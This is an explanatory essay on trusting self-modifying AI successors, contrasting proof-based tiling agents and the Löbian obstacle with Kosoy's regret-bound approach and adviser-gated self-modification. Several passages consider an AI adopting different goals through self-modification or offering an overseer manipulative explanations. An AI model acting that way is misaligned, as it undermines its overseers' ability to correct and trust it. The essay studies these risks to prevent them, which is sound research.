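# Regret guarantees on learning algorithms as a substitute for proofs about successor agents

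## What does it mean to trust a successor, and what is regret?

A capable enough artificial agent could rewrite its own program or build another agent to carry on its work. In either case, the resulting agent is a *successor*. Before doing either, the agent needs a reason to think that the successor will pursue the same goals or keep to the same safety rules. Its designers need a reason to think that it judges this well.

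Two lines of research have tried to supply these reasons. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety, turned to formal proof, in which the agent accepts a successor only after proving that it meets a stated criterion. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, starts instead from the theory of machine learning. In this approach, the designers prove a theorem that limits how much total reward the agent's learning algorithm can lose compared with the best possible behaviour. That loss is the algorithm's *regret*, and the theorem is a *regret bound*.

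### Approving what one cannot foresee

An agent builds a successor because the successor can do things that the agent cannot. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a parent agent cannot check what its successor would do in every scenario. If it could, the successor would be no smarter than its parent. So the parent has to base its approval on some general property of the successor.

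People extend this kind of trust to themselves all the time. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city but trusts a later self to work out the individual steps. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. On that view, an agent that merely learns for many years faces the same problem as one that writes a new program from scratch.

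A mistake in approving a successor is worse than an ordinary mistake because the successor then approves the next one. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if a system reaches very high intelligence by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about its modifications. A parent with a faulty test may approve a faulty successor, which then applies the same test, or a worse one, to its own successor. Suppose that each approval has an independent 1% chance of letting a bad successor through, and that no later version repairs the damage. After 100 generations, the chance that the latest successor is sound is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With an error rate of one in a million, it is 99.99%. Much of the appeal of proof is that it seems to offer near certainty at each step.

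The agent's trust in its successor is different from the designers' trust in the whole system. The agent has to judge one candidate at a time with its own reasoning, while the designers can study its entire decision procedure before they switch it on. They might have excellent grounds to trust an agent that rejects every modification, even though that agent has found no way to trust a successor. An agent with a bad criterion can also be fully confident in a successor that its designers would never accept. The designers may be able to prove things about the agent that it cannot prove about itself. That gap underlies the *Löbian obstacle*, which is that a consistent proof-based agent cannot prove in general that whatever its own theory proves is true, and so cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same theory.

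### The vocabulary of learning theory

Regret is a concept from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that act, observe what happens and collect rewards. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. A *policy* is a rule that picks the agent's next action, possibly at random, based on the same history. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, here between 0 and 1, and the agent aims to collect as much of it as possible. The reward can be a signal from outside the agent or a formula that scores what happens.

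Limiting how much future reward counts keeps the total reward finite. The limit can be a *horizon* $T$, the number of steps that count, or a *discount* factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon, so the agent looks ahead roughly 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$ and roughly 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.999$.

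Most theorems concern environments with a simple structure. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the environment is in one of a set of states, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A board game is close to an MDP if the position determines everything relevant. A negotiation in which the other side remembers old insults comes close only if the state includes that memory.

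The learner does not know which environment it is in. It has a *hypothesis class* $H$, the set of environments it considers possible, and a setting is *realizable* if the true environment belongs to $H$. Theorists often assume realizability for convenience, but this is a demanding assumption for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about, because such an agent is smaller than its environment and cannot hold an exact model of it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's survey of her programme, adds that a practical learner can usually handle only hypotheses that take little compute to simulate, and the real world may not be among them. If the true environment is outside $H$, the setting is *nonrealizable*, and a bound that covers only the members of $H$ no longer applies.

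### Regret

Write $E_{\mu,\pi}$ for the average outcome when policy $\pi$ runs in environment $\mu$, and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The regret of $\pi$ in $\mu$ over $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T)=\max_{\pi'}E_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-E_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of an agent that knew the environment from the start and acted optimally. Regret is therefore the expected reward lost through ignorance of the environment, plus any lost through incompetence, and it is never negative. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the discounted version, and multiplies the sum of rewards by $1-\gamma$ so that the total always lies between 0 and 1.

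A regret bound can take two forms. The worst-case form holds in every environment of the class:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T)\le R(T)\quad\text{for every }\mu\in H.$$

The Bayesian form starts from a *prior*, an assignment of probabilities $\zeta(\mu)$ to the members of the class, and caps only the average:

$$\sum_{\mu\in H}\zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T)\le R(T).$$

An algorithm has *sublinear regret* if its regret grows more slowly than the horizon, so that its average regret per step tends to zero. In Kosoy's discounted version, the corresponding condition is that regret tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A class of environments is *learnable* if a single algorithm has sublinear regret in every member. The algorithm may take the horizon as an input and behave differently when the horizon is longer. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that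 this makes any single environment learnable, whereas a policy that must be the same for all horizons may not achieve sublinear regret even in one environment.

### Two slot machines

The smallest interesting case is a player choosing between two slot machines. Each pull pays one coin or nothing. The left machine pays with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.5, but the player does not know this. The best policy pulls the left machine every time and earns an expected $0.6T$ coins over $T$ pulls. The player tries each machine 50 times, then stays with whichever paid more often, flipping a coin to choose if they are tied.

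The 50 trial pulls on the left machine cost no regret, and the 50 on the right cost 0.1 coins each, which makes 5. After that the player may have picked the wrong machine. The left machine wins 30 times on average and the right 25, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 5, so luck makes the right machine look better about 16% of the time. Every later pull then loses $0.16\times 0.1=0.016$ coins on average, and for horizons above 100

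$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\approx 5+0.016\,(T-100).$$

That comes to about 19 coins over 1,000 pulls, about 160 over 10,000 and about 16,000 over a million. The loss per pull never drops below 0.016, so this player's regret is linear. This happens because the trial has a fixed length, and a player who draws the wrong conclusion from it never rechecks it.

A longer trial helps only if the game is long enough. With 500 tries of each machine the player picks wrongly less than once in a thousand games, and the regret over 10,000 pulls falls to about 51. Over 1,000 pulls the same trial would use up the whole game and cost 50 coins, against 19 for the shorter one. So the trial should grow with the horizon, but more slowly than the horizon does. Take $\sqrt{T}$ tries of each machine, and let $\Delta$ be the unknown gap between their average payouts. The trial costs $\Delta\sqrt{T}$. Hoeffding's inequality,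 a standard result about averages of independent samples, puts the chance of a wrong choice at no more than $e^{-\Delta^2\sqrt{T}}$, so the remaining pulls cost at most $\Delta T e^{-\Delta^2\sqrt{T}}$. This last expression is largest when $\Delta=T^{-1/4}/\sqrt{2}$, where it is about $0.43\,T^{3/4}$. Since $\Delta$ is at most 1, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\sqrt{T}+0.43\,T^{3/4}$$

for every pair of machines whose pulls are independent and whose odds stay fixed.

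This is a worst-case regret bound, and it is sublinear, so the class of all such pairs is learnable. At 10,000 pulls the bound is 530 coins, although the player's actual regret on our two machines would be about 85. The bound is higher because it also has to cover pairs with the gap that causes this player the most regret. Better algorithms have tighter bounds. Theorists call the problem a multi-armed bandit, and Kosoy cites it as the case of reinforcement learning without states, for which algorithms with guaranteed sublinear regret are well known. If the casino changes the odds halfway through the evening, the true environment is outside the class and the guarantee no longer applies.

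Worst-case and Bayesian regret can differ greatly for a player who always pulls the left machine. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.99 to the left machine being the better one and 0.01 to the right, with the same payouts of 0.6 and 0.5. Over 1,000 pulls, the player has no regret if the left machine is better and 100 coins of regret if the right one is. The worst-case regret is therefore 100 coins, while the Bayesian regret, which is the average over the prior, is $0.01\times100=1$ coin. Low Bayesian regret does not rule out a large loss in an environment that is improbable under the prior.

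Because regret is never negative, the regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior probability, which here is exactly $1/0.01=100$. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, a Bayesian bound therefore becomes a worst-case bound that is $N$ times larger, as Kosoy notes of her own theorem. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows, similarly, that if a class with countably many members is learnable at all, then an agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior that gives every member some weight also learns every member. Over long horizons, the two kinds of guarantee are thus closer than the lazy player suggests, but the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful for a hypothesis with a tiny prior probability. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues for wanting a guarantee in each environment because we only ever observe one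 universe. Doing well on average over many possible universes does not explain why an agent should do well in ours.

### Mistakes that last

A wrong pull at a slot machine costs a tenth of a coin and doesn't affect later pulls. Kosoy gives a small MDP in which one wrong action affects all later rewards. The agent starts in a state where action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while action $b$ moves the agent permanently to a second state where every action earns 0. Taking $b$ at the first step of a 10,000-step game loses nearly 10,000 units of reward.

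An action like $b$ is a *trap*, meaning that it irreversibly loses a substantial part of the long-run value the agent could have had. (Kosoy's paper applies the word to the resulting state.) If every policy ends in the same barren state at the same time, no action that leads there is a trap, because no other choice would have avoided the loss. A self-modification that installs the wrong goals is a plausible example of a trap, since an agent with the original goals is no longer in control and can't undo the change. Ordinary regret bounds fail when there are traps, because a learner that can find out what an action does only by trying it may be unable to recover.

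### Two kinds of assurance

The two research programmes, then, aim at different kinds of theorem. On the side of proof, the conclusion has the form:

> This successor satisfies the criterion.

On the side of learning theory it has the form:

> This algorithm loses at most $R(T)$ over $T$ steps in any environment of class $H$.

A proof about a successor is a *per-action guarantee*: it covers one particular action or successor, so the agent needs a new proof for every candidate it considers. The designers prove a regret bound once, before the algorithm starts, and it bounds the total regret over all $T$ steps without referring to any individual successor. Both guarantees depend on assumptions they do not establish. The proof depends on the agent's axioms and description of the world being right, and on the criterion being worth satisfying. The regret bound depends on the true environment being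 in $H$, and on the reward measuring what the designers care about.

Neither theorem implies the other. A successor that does nothing may satisfy a criterion that forbids certain harms and still have enormous regret. An algorithm can satisfy its regret bound and still approve a successor that fails the criterion, if the resulting loss is within $R(T)$. If the agent can notice the failure and reverse it after a few steps, the loss may be well within the bound. If the approval is a trap that the agent cannot undo, the loss grows with the horizon, and a sublinear bound can hold only if the probability of making that approval shrinks as the horizon grows.

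## What did proofs about successors promise, and where did they get stuck?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the proof-based approach in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted an agent that *tiles*, meaning that it approves successors that share its goals or safety criterion, these approve theirs, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Each approval had to rest on a mathematical proof. The obstacle was a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and much of the later work tries to get around it.

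### The case for proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky argues that a self-modification should not add its own independent chance of catastrophe to the total. Suppose an agent rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its goals. The chance of at least one ruinous rewrite is

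$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^9}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

To keep the total risk below 1%, the agent would have to limit the risk of each rewrite to about one in 100 billion. Testing can't establish a rate that low, because even if no test failed, the agent would need about 300 billion independent trials to be 95% confident, and as many again for the next rewrite.

Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way. If the axioms are true, every theorem proved from them is true, including the billionth. The axioms may be false, but the agent takes that risk only once, so a 1% chance that they are false is still a 1% chance after a billion rewrites. Engineers already reason like this where failure would be very serious. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of autopilot software, for which people often use formal logic.

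People predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving anything, and perhaps an artificial agent could too. A person who existed as a computer simulation and could edit her own brain might get through a few careful edits this way. But a billion edits would require far more confidence in each one than ordinary reasoning seems able to give, and a bad edit would distort every later decision, including those about further edits.

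The argument assumes that errors are permanent and that their rate stays constant. An agent that can notice and undo bad edits can tolerate many more of them. A falling error rate would also help. If the chance of a fatal error starts at one in 2,000 and halves with each rewrite, the total chance never exceeds one in 1,000, however many rewrites follow. A reader of *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggested aiming for a guarantee of this kind. Payor replied that one would still need a reason to trust the probabilities.

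### What the parent has to prove

The agent in these models reasons in a formal theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules strong enough to describe programs and proofs. A common choice is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, since numbers can encode both programs and proofs. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(a)$ be the statement that taking action $a$ either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent's criterion is:

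> Take action $a$ only after finding a proof of $\mathrm{Safe}(a)$ in $T$.

Building a successor is an action, so the parent needs a proof that building it is safe. Suppose the child would use the same theory $T$ and criterion as the parent. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The parent can then reason as follows.

1. The child acts only on proofs. So for every action $b$, if the child takes $b$, then $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)$. The parent can confirm this by reading the child's code.
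2. Building the child is safe if all of the child's actions are safe. So the parent wants to show that if the child takes $b$, then $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, the parent needs $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)\to\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ for every $b$.

A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. For the third step, the parent has to prove inside $T$ that $T$ is sound in what it proves about safety.

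The parent could do without the formula if it found each of the child's proofs itself, because a parent that has proved $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ can accept $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$. But a parent can't work out in advance everything that a smarter child will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about smarter agents under this restriction.

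Ordinary program verification avoids this difficulty. An engineer can divide a program's possible states into finitely many groups, check every transition between groups, and conclude that the program never reaches a forbidden state. A cautious agent could build only successors that it can check this way. Soares and Fallenstein accept that such methods might keep a military drone to its rules of engagement, but they regard an artificial general that runs an entire war as a different problem. The methods are even less suited to the millionth agent in a line, which the 999,999th designed on principles that the first agent doesn't understand. Since the first agent can't check that design, it can only argue that each agent in the line builds safe successors because its own builder made sure of it. This argument relies at every step on proofs that the first agent has never seen.

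### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic:

> If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$.

So $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it already proves $\varphi$. If $T$ proved $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)\to\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ for every action $b$, it would also prove $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ for every $b$. A parent that trusted its child's proofs on this basis would therefore approve any action, including one that destroys everything the parent values.

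The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to its own provability:

$$L\leftrightarrow(\Box L\to\varphi).$$

Gödel's technique for self-reference produces such a sentence for any $\varphi$. The proof also needs three facts about provability. If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. $T$ proves this first fact about itself. And $T$ proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. Then $T$ proves each of these lines:

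1. $\Box L\to\Box(\Box L\to\varphi)$, because $L$ implies $\Box L\to\varphi$.
2. $\Box L\to(\Box\Box L\to\Box\varphi)$, from line 1 and the third fact.
3. $\Box L\to\Box\Box L$, by the second fact.
4. $\Box L\to\Box\varphi$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box L\to\varphi$, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. $L$, because line 5 is equivalent to $L$.
7. $\Box L$, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. $\varphi$, from lines 5 and 7.

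If $\varphi$ is a contradiction, then $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

This is the Löbian obstacle. If $T$ is sound, every action the child takes is safe, and a designer who accepts that $T$ is sound can prove this. The parent cannot give the same proof, because it reasons only in $T$, and the soundness of $T$ is an assumption that goes beyond $T$.

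An obvious repair, letting the agent rely on proofs about proofs to any depth, makes things worse. Under this repair, an action is *acceptable* if it is safe or provably acceptable, and the agent may take any action that it proves acceptable. The definition makes every provably acceptable action acceptable, which is the premise of Löb's theorem. $T$ therefore proves that every action is acceptable, and the agent's criterion no longer excludes anything.

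### Descending trust

A theory can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove it. Let $T_0$ be PA, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. A parent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a child that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. After 100 approvals, the latest agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve a child that also uses $T_0$.

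Starting higher, at $T_{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ for instance, only lengthens the countdown. If the agent starts with $T_\omega$, which combines all the finite levels, it can approve a child at any level $n$, but it has to pick a particular $n$, and the countdown from there is finite. Larger infinite starting points don't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite) ends.

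Each child is also weaker at mathematics than its parent, even though successors were meant to be more capable. The standard illustration is a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching tree that grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins in the end. $T_1$ can prove this for hydras of all heights at once, while PA can prove it only for each height separately. An agent that relies on this argument drops a level each time it approves a successor, even if the new version differs only in a faster sorting routine.

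Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a sequence of theories that don't get weaker at each step. Each theory includes an axiom about the soundness of the next, but the axiom at level $n$ applies only if $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. The theories can verify this condition for any particular $n$ but not for all $n$ together, which is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. But the agent's theory then proves that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. It would be strange to build that into an agent whose reasoning we want to trust.

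### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets parent and child use the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and for each formula $\varphi$ the axiom

$$\kappa>0\to\big(\Box_\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)\to\varphi(\kappa-1)\big),$$

where $\Box_\kappa$ means provable in this same extended theory. If the theory proves something about $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ isn't zero, then the agent may conclude the same thing about $\kappa-1$.

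The agent acts when it has proved that the result will be safe for $\kappa$ steps. Suppose it considers building a child with the same theory and criterion. The child will act only on a proof of safety for $\kappa$ steps, from which the parent can infer safety for $\kappa-1$ steps. If the earlier step of building the child is also harmless, the total is $\kappa$ steps, as the criterion requires. If $\kappa$ is zero, there are no steps to check. The parent can therefore approve the child, which can approve its own child in the same way.

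The theory is true whichever number $\kappa$ stands for, and is therefore consistent. The proof is by induction. If $\kappa=0$, the new axioms hold trivially because their condition fails. If the theory is true when $\kappa=n$, then anything it proves about $\kappa$ holds for $n$, which is what the new axioms require when $\kappa=n+1$. A designer can therefore conclude that if an agent proves safety for $\kappa$ steps, safety holds for any number of steps.

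The agent can't draw that conclusion, because if the theory could prove $\kappa>0$, the axioms would give $\Box_\kappa\varphi\to\varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ that doesn't mention $\kappa$, and Löb's theorem would make the theory inconsistent. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that trust doesn't run out here, because no later agent discovers that $\kappa$ is too small, or anything else about it, and the agent can always tile. The drawback is that the agent bases all its decisions on a number with no clear meaning, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a rational agent to believe such a theory.

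### Limiting the length of proofs

A real agent can search only through proofs of limited length, and for a single fixed limit this removes the obstacle in principle. Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for the statement that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ bits. $T$ can prove $\Box_k\varphi\to\varphi$ by checking every string of up to $k$ bits. If one of them is a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ follows. If none is, the premise is false. But at $k=1{,}000$ there are more than $10^{301}$ strings to check. A parent that relies on this method can vouch only for a child with a far smaller proof limit than its own, so the limit must again shrink with each generation.

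Löb's theorem also restricts arguments that cover all proof-length limits at once, which might otherwise have saved work. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that a version of the theorem holds for agents with bounded resources. Roughly, suppose $T$ proves for all large $k$ that if $\varphi(k)$ has a proof within a certain length, then $\varphi(k)$ is true. If the permitted length grows fast enough with $k$, then $T$ proves $\varphi(k)$ for all large $k$. An agent therefore can't avoid the obstacle just by pointing out that its proofs are finite.

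Critch uses the bounded theorem to get programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two programs read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. If there is a short proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. This conditional is the theorem's premise, so the programs do cooperate when the limits on proof length are large enough. Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a trivial difference in code could prevent cooperation.

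### The chocolate problem

The forum contributor cousin_it applied the same trick to successors in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A program $X$ is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program $Y$, whose source code it can read, as its successor. $X$ wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. Otherwise it loses. For simplicity, $X$ can consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given statement.

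All the candidates say yes to chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept.

| $X$ accepts $Y$ if | Does $X$ accept itself? | Does $X$ accept every program that PA proves to be a winner? | Does $X$ win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | no | no | yes |
| $Y$ has the same source code as $X$ | yes | no | yes |
| PA proves that $Y$ wins | no | yes | yes |
| PA proves that if $X$ wins, then $Y$ wins | yes | yes | no |
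| PA proves that $Y$ can't lose in fewer steps than $X$ | yes | yes | yes |

The Löbian obstacle affects the program that requires a proof that $Y$ wins before accepting $Y$. If PA proved that this program wins, PA would also prove that the program never accepts one that refuses chocolate. But the program would accept one that refuses chocolate if PA proved the false statement that the refusing program wins. PA would therefore prove that PA doesn't prove this false statement, and so would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

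The next rule in the table demands less and fails in the opposite way, by accepting too many programs. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "if $X$ wins, then $Y$ wins". If PA proves $\varphi$, then $X$ accepts $Y$. And if $X$ accepts $Y$, then $X$ can win only if $Y$ does, so $\varphi$ is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, whatever $Y$ is. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $\varphi$, through the same reasoning that produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So $X$ accepts every program it meets, including those that refuse chocolate.

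The successful rule counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, in three if it accepts a program that accepts a refuser, and so on. (A commenter took steps to mean computing time and found a counterexample: a program that runs $X$ to the end and then refuses chocolate. Counting successors avoids this.) $X$ accepts $Y$ if PA proves the following:

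> For every $n$, if $X$ can't lose within $n$ steps, then $Y$ can't lose within $n$ steps.

$X$ can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. Suppose it can't lose within $n$ steps. PA is sound, so no successor that $X$ accepts can lose within $n$ steps either. Reaching a successor takes one step, so $X$ can't lose within $n+1$ steps. By induction $X$ never loses.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply here because the two sides differ by one step. If $X$ accepts $Y$, and $X$ can't lose within $n+1$ steps, then $Y$ can't lose within $n$. The rule requires something stronger, that $Y$ is safe for $n$ steps whenever $X$ is, and this doesn't follow from the acceptance. So the argument that showed the previous rule accepts everyone doesn't work for this one. Parametric polymorphism relies on a similar shift, from $\kappa$ to $\kappa-1$.

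To accept itself, $X$ needs only the trivial fact that it can't lose in fewer steps than itself. It has no proof that it wins. The induction uses the soundness of PA at every step, so we can carry it out but $X$ can't. $X$'s proof shows only that $Y$ is no closer to losing than $X$ is. Designers who trust PA, as nearly all mathematicians do, can turn this into an assurance about the whole line of successors. This is a real success, but it depends on a toy world where only one question matters and on an oracle that no actual program could have.

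Payor replaces the oracle with a different definition of goodness. A program is good if it says yes to chocolate and $T$ proves that each successor it accepts is good. If $X$ accepts exactly those programs that $T$ proves good, then $X$ is good almost by definition, since it says yes to chocolate and accepts only provably good successors. $T$ easily proves this, so $X$ accepts itself. It also accepts every program that $T$ proves to be a winner in the original sense. But it rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because accepting it would require the missing step from "$T$ proves that $\varphi$ is provable" to "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Payor calls his solution brittle. He had to design it by hand for this problem, and he thinks a better theory of self-trust should produce such solutions without special care.

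### What the proofs leave open

PA is about numbers, and an agent also needs axioms about the world. The agent's proofs are only as good as its description of its hardware and surroundings. If the description assumes that memory never changes by itself, a proof that a successor keeps its goals doesn't cover what happens after a stray particle flips a bit. Yudkowsky therefore restricts his case to certain early self-modifications inside a computer chip, which is close to deterministic. He expects proof to suit these, but concedes that first-order logic, the kind the paper uses, is a poor fit for most of the world outside the chip.

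Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start with known deterministic environments, extend their formalism to partly unknown deterministic ones, and offer what they call "a very crude extension" to probabilities. The main difficulty is that logical proof is *monotonic*, meaning that new premises never overturn an old conclusion, while new evidence can overturn a judgement of probability. A parent that has proved a plan safe therefore needn't worry about what its child will learn later, but one that only thinks the plan is probably safe knows that the child may come to disagree, perhaps with good reason. Their paper has no general criterion for when to approve such a child.

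It is also unclear how far the Löbian obstacle extends beyond logic. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They also sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. These positions may be compatible, since a probabilistic logic that assigns probabilities to its own statements can reintroduce the self-reference that an ordinary probabilistic agent avoids.

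The criterion is also too weak to guide action, because it ranks all actions that provably achieve the goal equally, even wasteful ones. Requiring a proof that an action is the best one available would be too strong for any agent with limited computing power. Yudkowsky considers an intermediate rule, Schmidhuber's criterion for when a self-improving program should replace its own code, but finds it underspecified.

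Yudkowsky compares the models to a description of perfect chess for a player with unlimited computing power. Such a description won't give anyone a working chess program, but someone who can't produce it hasn't understood the game. He doesn't claim that the models resemble a realistic AI. A commenter on his post objected that one could make up a dozen other models of self-improving AI with as good a claim to be relevant. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model lets people say exactly what it can't do, which is how work on a new problem usually starts. The commenter replied that there might be something like $10^{10}$ equally plausible models, so work on any one of them would almost certainly prove irrelevant. By Yudkowsky's standard, at least, the programme did well, because the Löbian obstacle precisely states a difficulty that nobody working on self-modification had to face while the problem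 stayed informal.

It is less clear that a better answer to Löb's theorem would help an agent that has to learn about its environment. Suppose a player at the two slot machines, which pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, wants to win at least 550 coins in 1,000 pulls. No strategy provably achieves this, because even the better machine might pay out too rarely, so an agent that waited for a proof would never pull a lever.

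## How could a regret bound take the place of those proofs?

A learning agent can choose between slot machines without proving which one pays better. It estimates the payoffs, acts on the estimates and corrects them as results come in. It might choose among candidate successors the same way, if there is good reason to trust how it learns. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the aim of the older work as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, even when those versions are far more intelligent than the agent. A regret bound would instead limit the total reward the agent loses through its misjudgements.

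Kosoy's central claim, in the 2018 essay that set out her agenda, is that regret bounds can serve as alignment guarantees. The essay also has a short section on self-improvement, but she did not present regret bounds as a replacement for proofs about successors. The argument connecting the claim and that section to the Löbian obstacle is a reconstruction.

### Alignment as a performance guarantee

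Kosoy begins with the mathematical properties that a safe and capable agent should have, and the one she usually studies is a regret bound. She treats any particular algorithm mainly as a way to show that some agent can have these properties. If the reward measures what people value, she regards a performance guarantee as "to some extent" a guarantee of alignment. She therefore concludes that proving alignment guarantees means proving suitable regret bounds.

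Suppose a chemical plant's control system earns a reward of 1 for each day without an accident and 0 for each day with one. If its regret over 10,000 days is at most 316, we can expect at most 316 more accident days than under the best possible policy. This is a safety guarantee, but it allows accidents and doesn't cover harm that nobody records.

The claim depends heavily on the condition on the reward. If the agent simply received an aligned reward at every step, the claim would amount to little more than that an agent good at earning reward does what we want. Kosoy answers that a bound can hold even when the agent doesn't see the true reward. In her models with an adviser, the agent has to learn about the reward partly from what the adviser does. Her *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a regret bound for an agent that can't perceive its reward but can estimate it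 at any moment through a possibly costly experiment. Theorems like these cover learning the goal as well as pursuing it, but they still assume that the adviser's behaviour, or the experiment, is good evidence of what people value.

Kosoy and Yudkowsky differ over what to prove, but they want theorems for much the same reasons. There may be only one chance to get a powerful system right, and without a theory it is hard to know whether evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

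### Self-modification as a trap

Kosoy gave recursive self-improvement low priority in 2018. She thought the idea of very rapid growth through self-improvement had little rigorous support, and that it was very unclear whether the first artificial general intelligence would work this way. In her section on the subject, she makes a few observations but proves no theorems.

Kosoy's main observation is that the dangers of self-modification are traps. Ordinary reinforcement learning separates the agent's algorithm from its environment and assumes that the environment can't alter the algorithm. Self-modification violates this assumption. She restores the separation by treating any event that destroys the agent, including a change to its source code, as a move into a state it can never leave. The reward in that state should reflect how well the world goes on without the agent.

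Suppose an agent earns 0.6 a step and can replace itself with either of two new versions. By the agent's own measure, the first would earn 0.9 a step, and the second, which has different goals, would earn 0.1. Both changes are permanent, but only the second is a trap, because it loses 0.8 a step forever compared with the first.

Since the AI can't safely test modifications by trying them, Kosoy expects it at first only to suggest them and let an adviser decide. The adviser approves a modification only if it comes with an explanation, in ordinary language, of why it is safe and worthwhile. To keep the explanation honest, the AI picks one that the adviser might have written. Kosoy has theorems about agents that hand decisions to an adviser, but they don't cover such explanations.

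If advisers don't write manipulative explanations when left to themselves, an AI that imitates them well won't either. But an honest explanation can still be wrong, and an adviser may be unable to write a correct one for a modification far beyond what they could have designed. A commenter raised a similar worry with Kosoy about an AI that plans a nuclear reactor when its adviser doesn't understand reactors. She replied that the adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the AI wouldn't either. This may well keep the AI cautious, but the adviser still has to judge the explanation.

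### Self-modification as a game

Kosoy also suggests viewing self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent. The state of the game consists of the state of the world, $s$, and the version now running, $i$. Only version $i$ can act. It can take an ordinary action, which may change $s$, or modify itself, which changes $i$ to some other version $j$ that then makes the decisions. A guarantee about how learners perform in such games would therefore have consequences for self-modification.

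She thinks it might be possible to assume the game is perfectly cooperative, because modifications that change the utility function can count as traps. A theorem about the game would then only have to deal with versions that share the agent's goals but may differ in competence. Something else, such as the adviser, would have to keep out versions with different goals.

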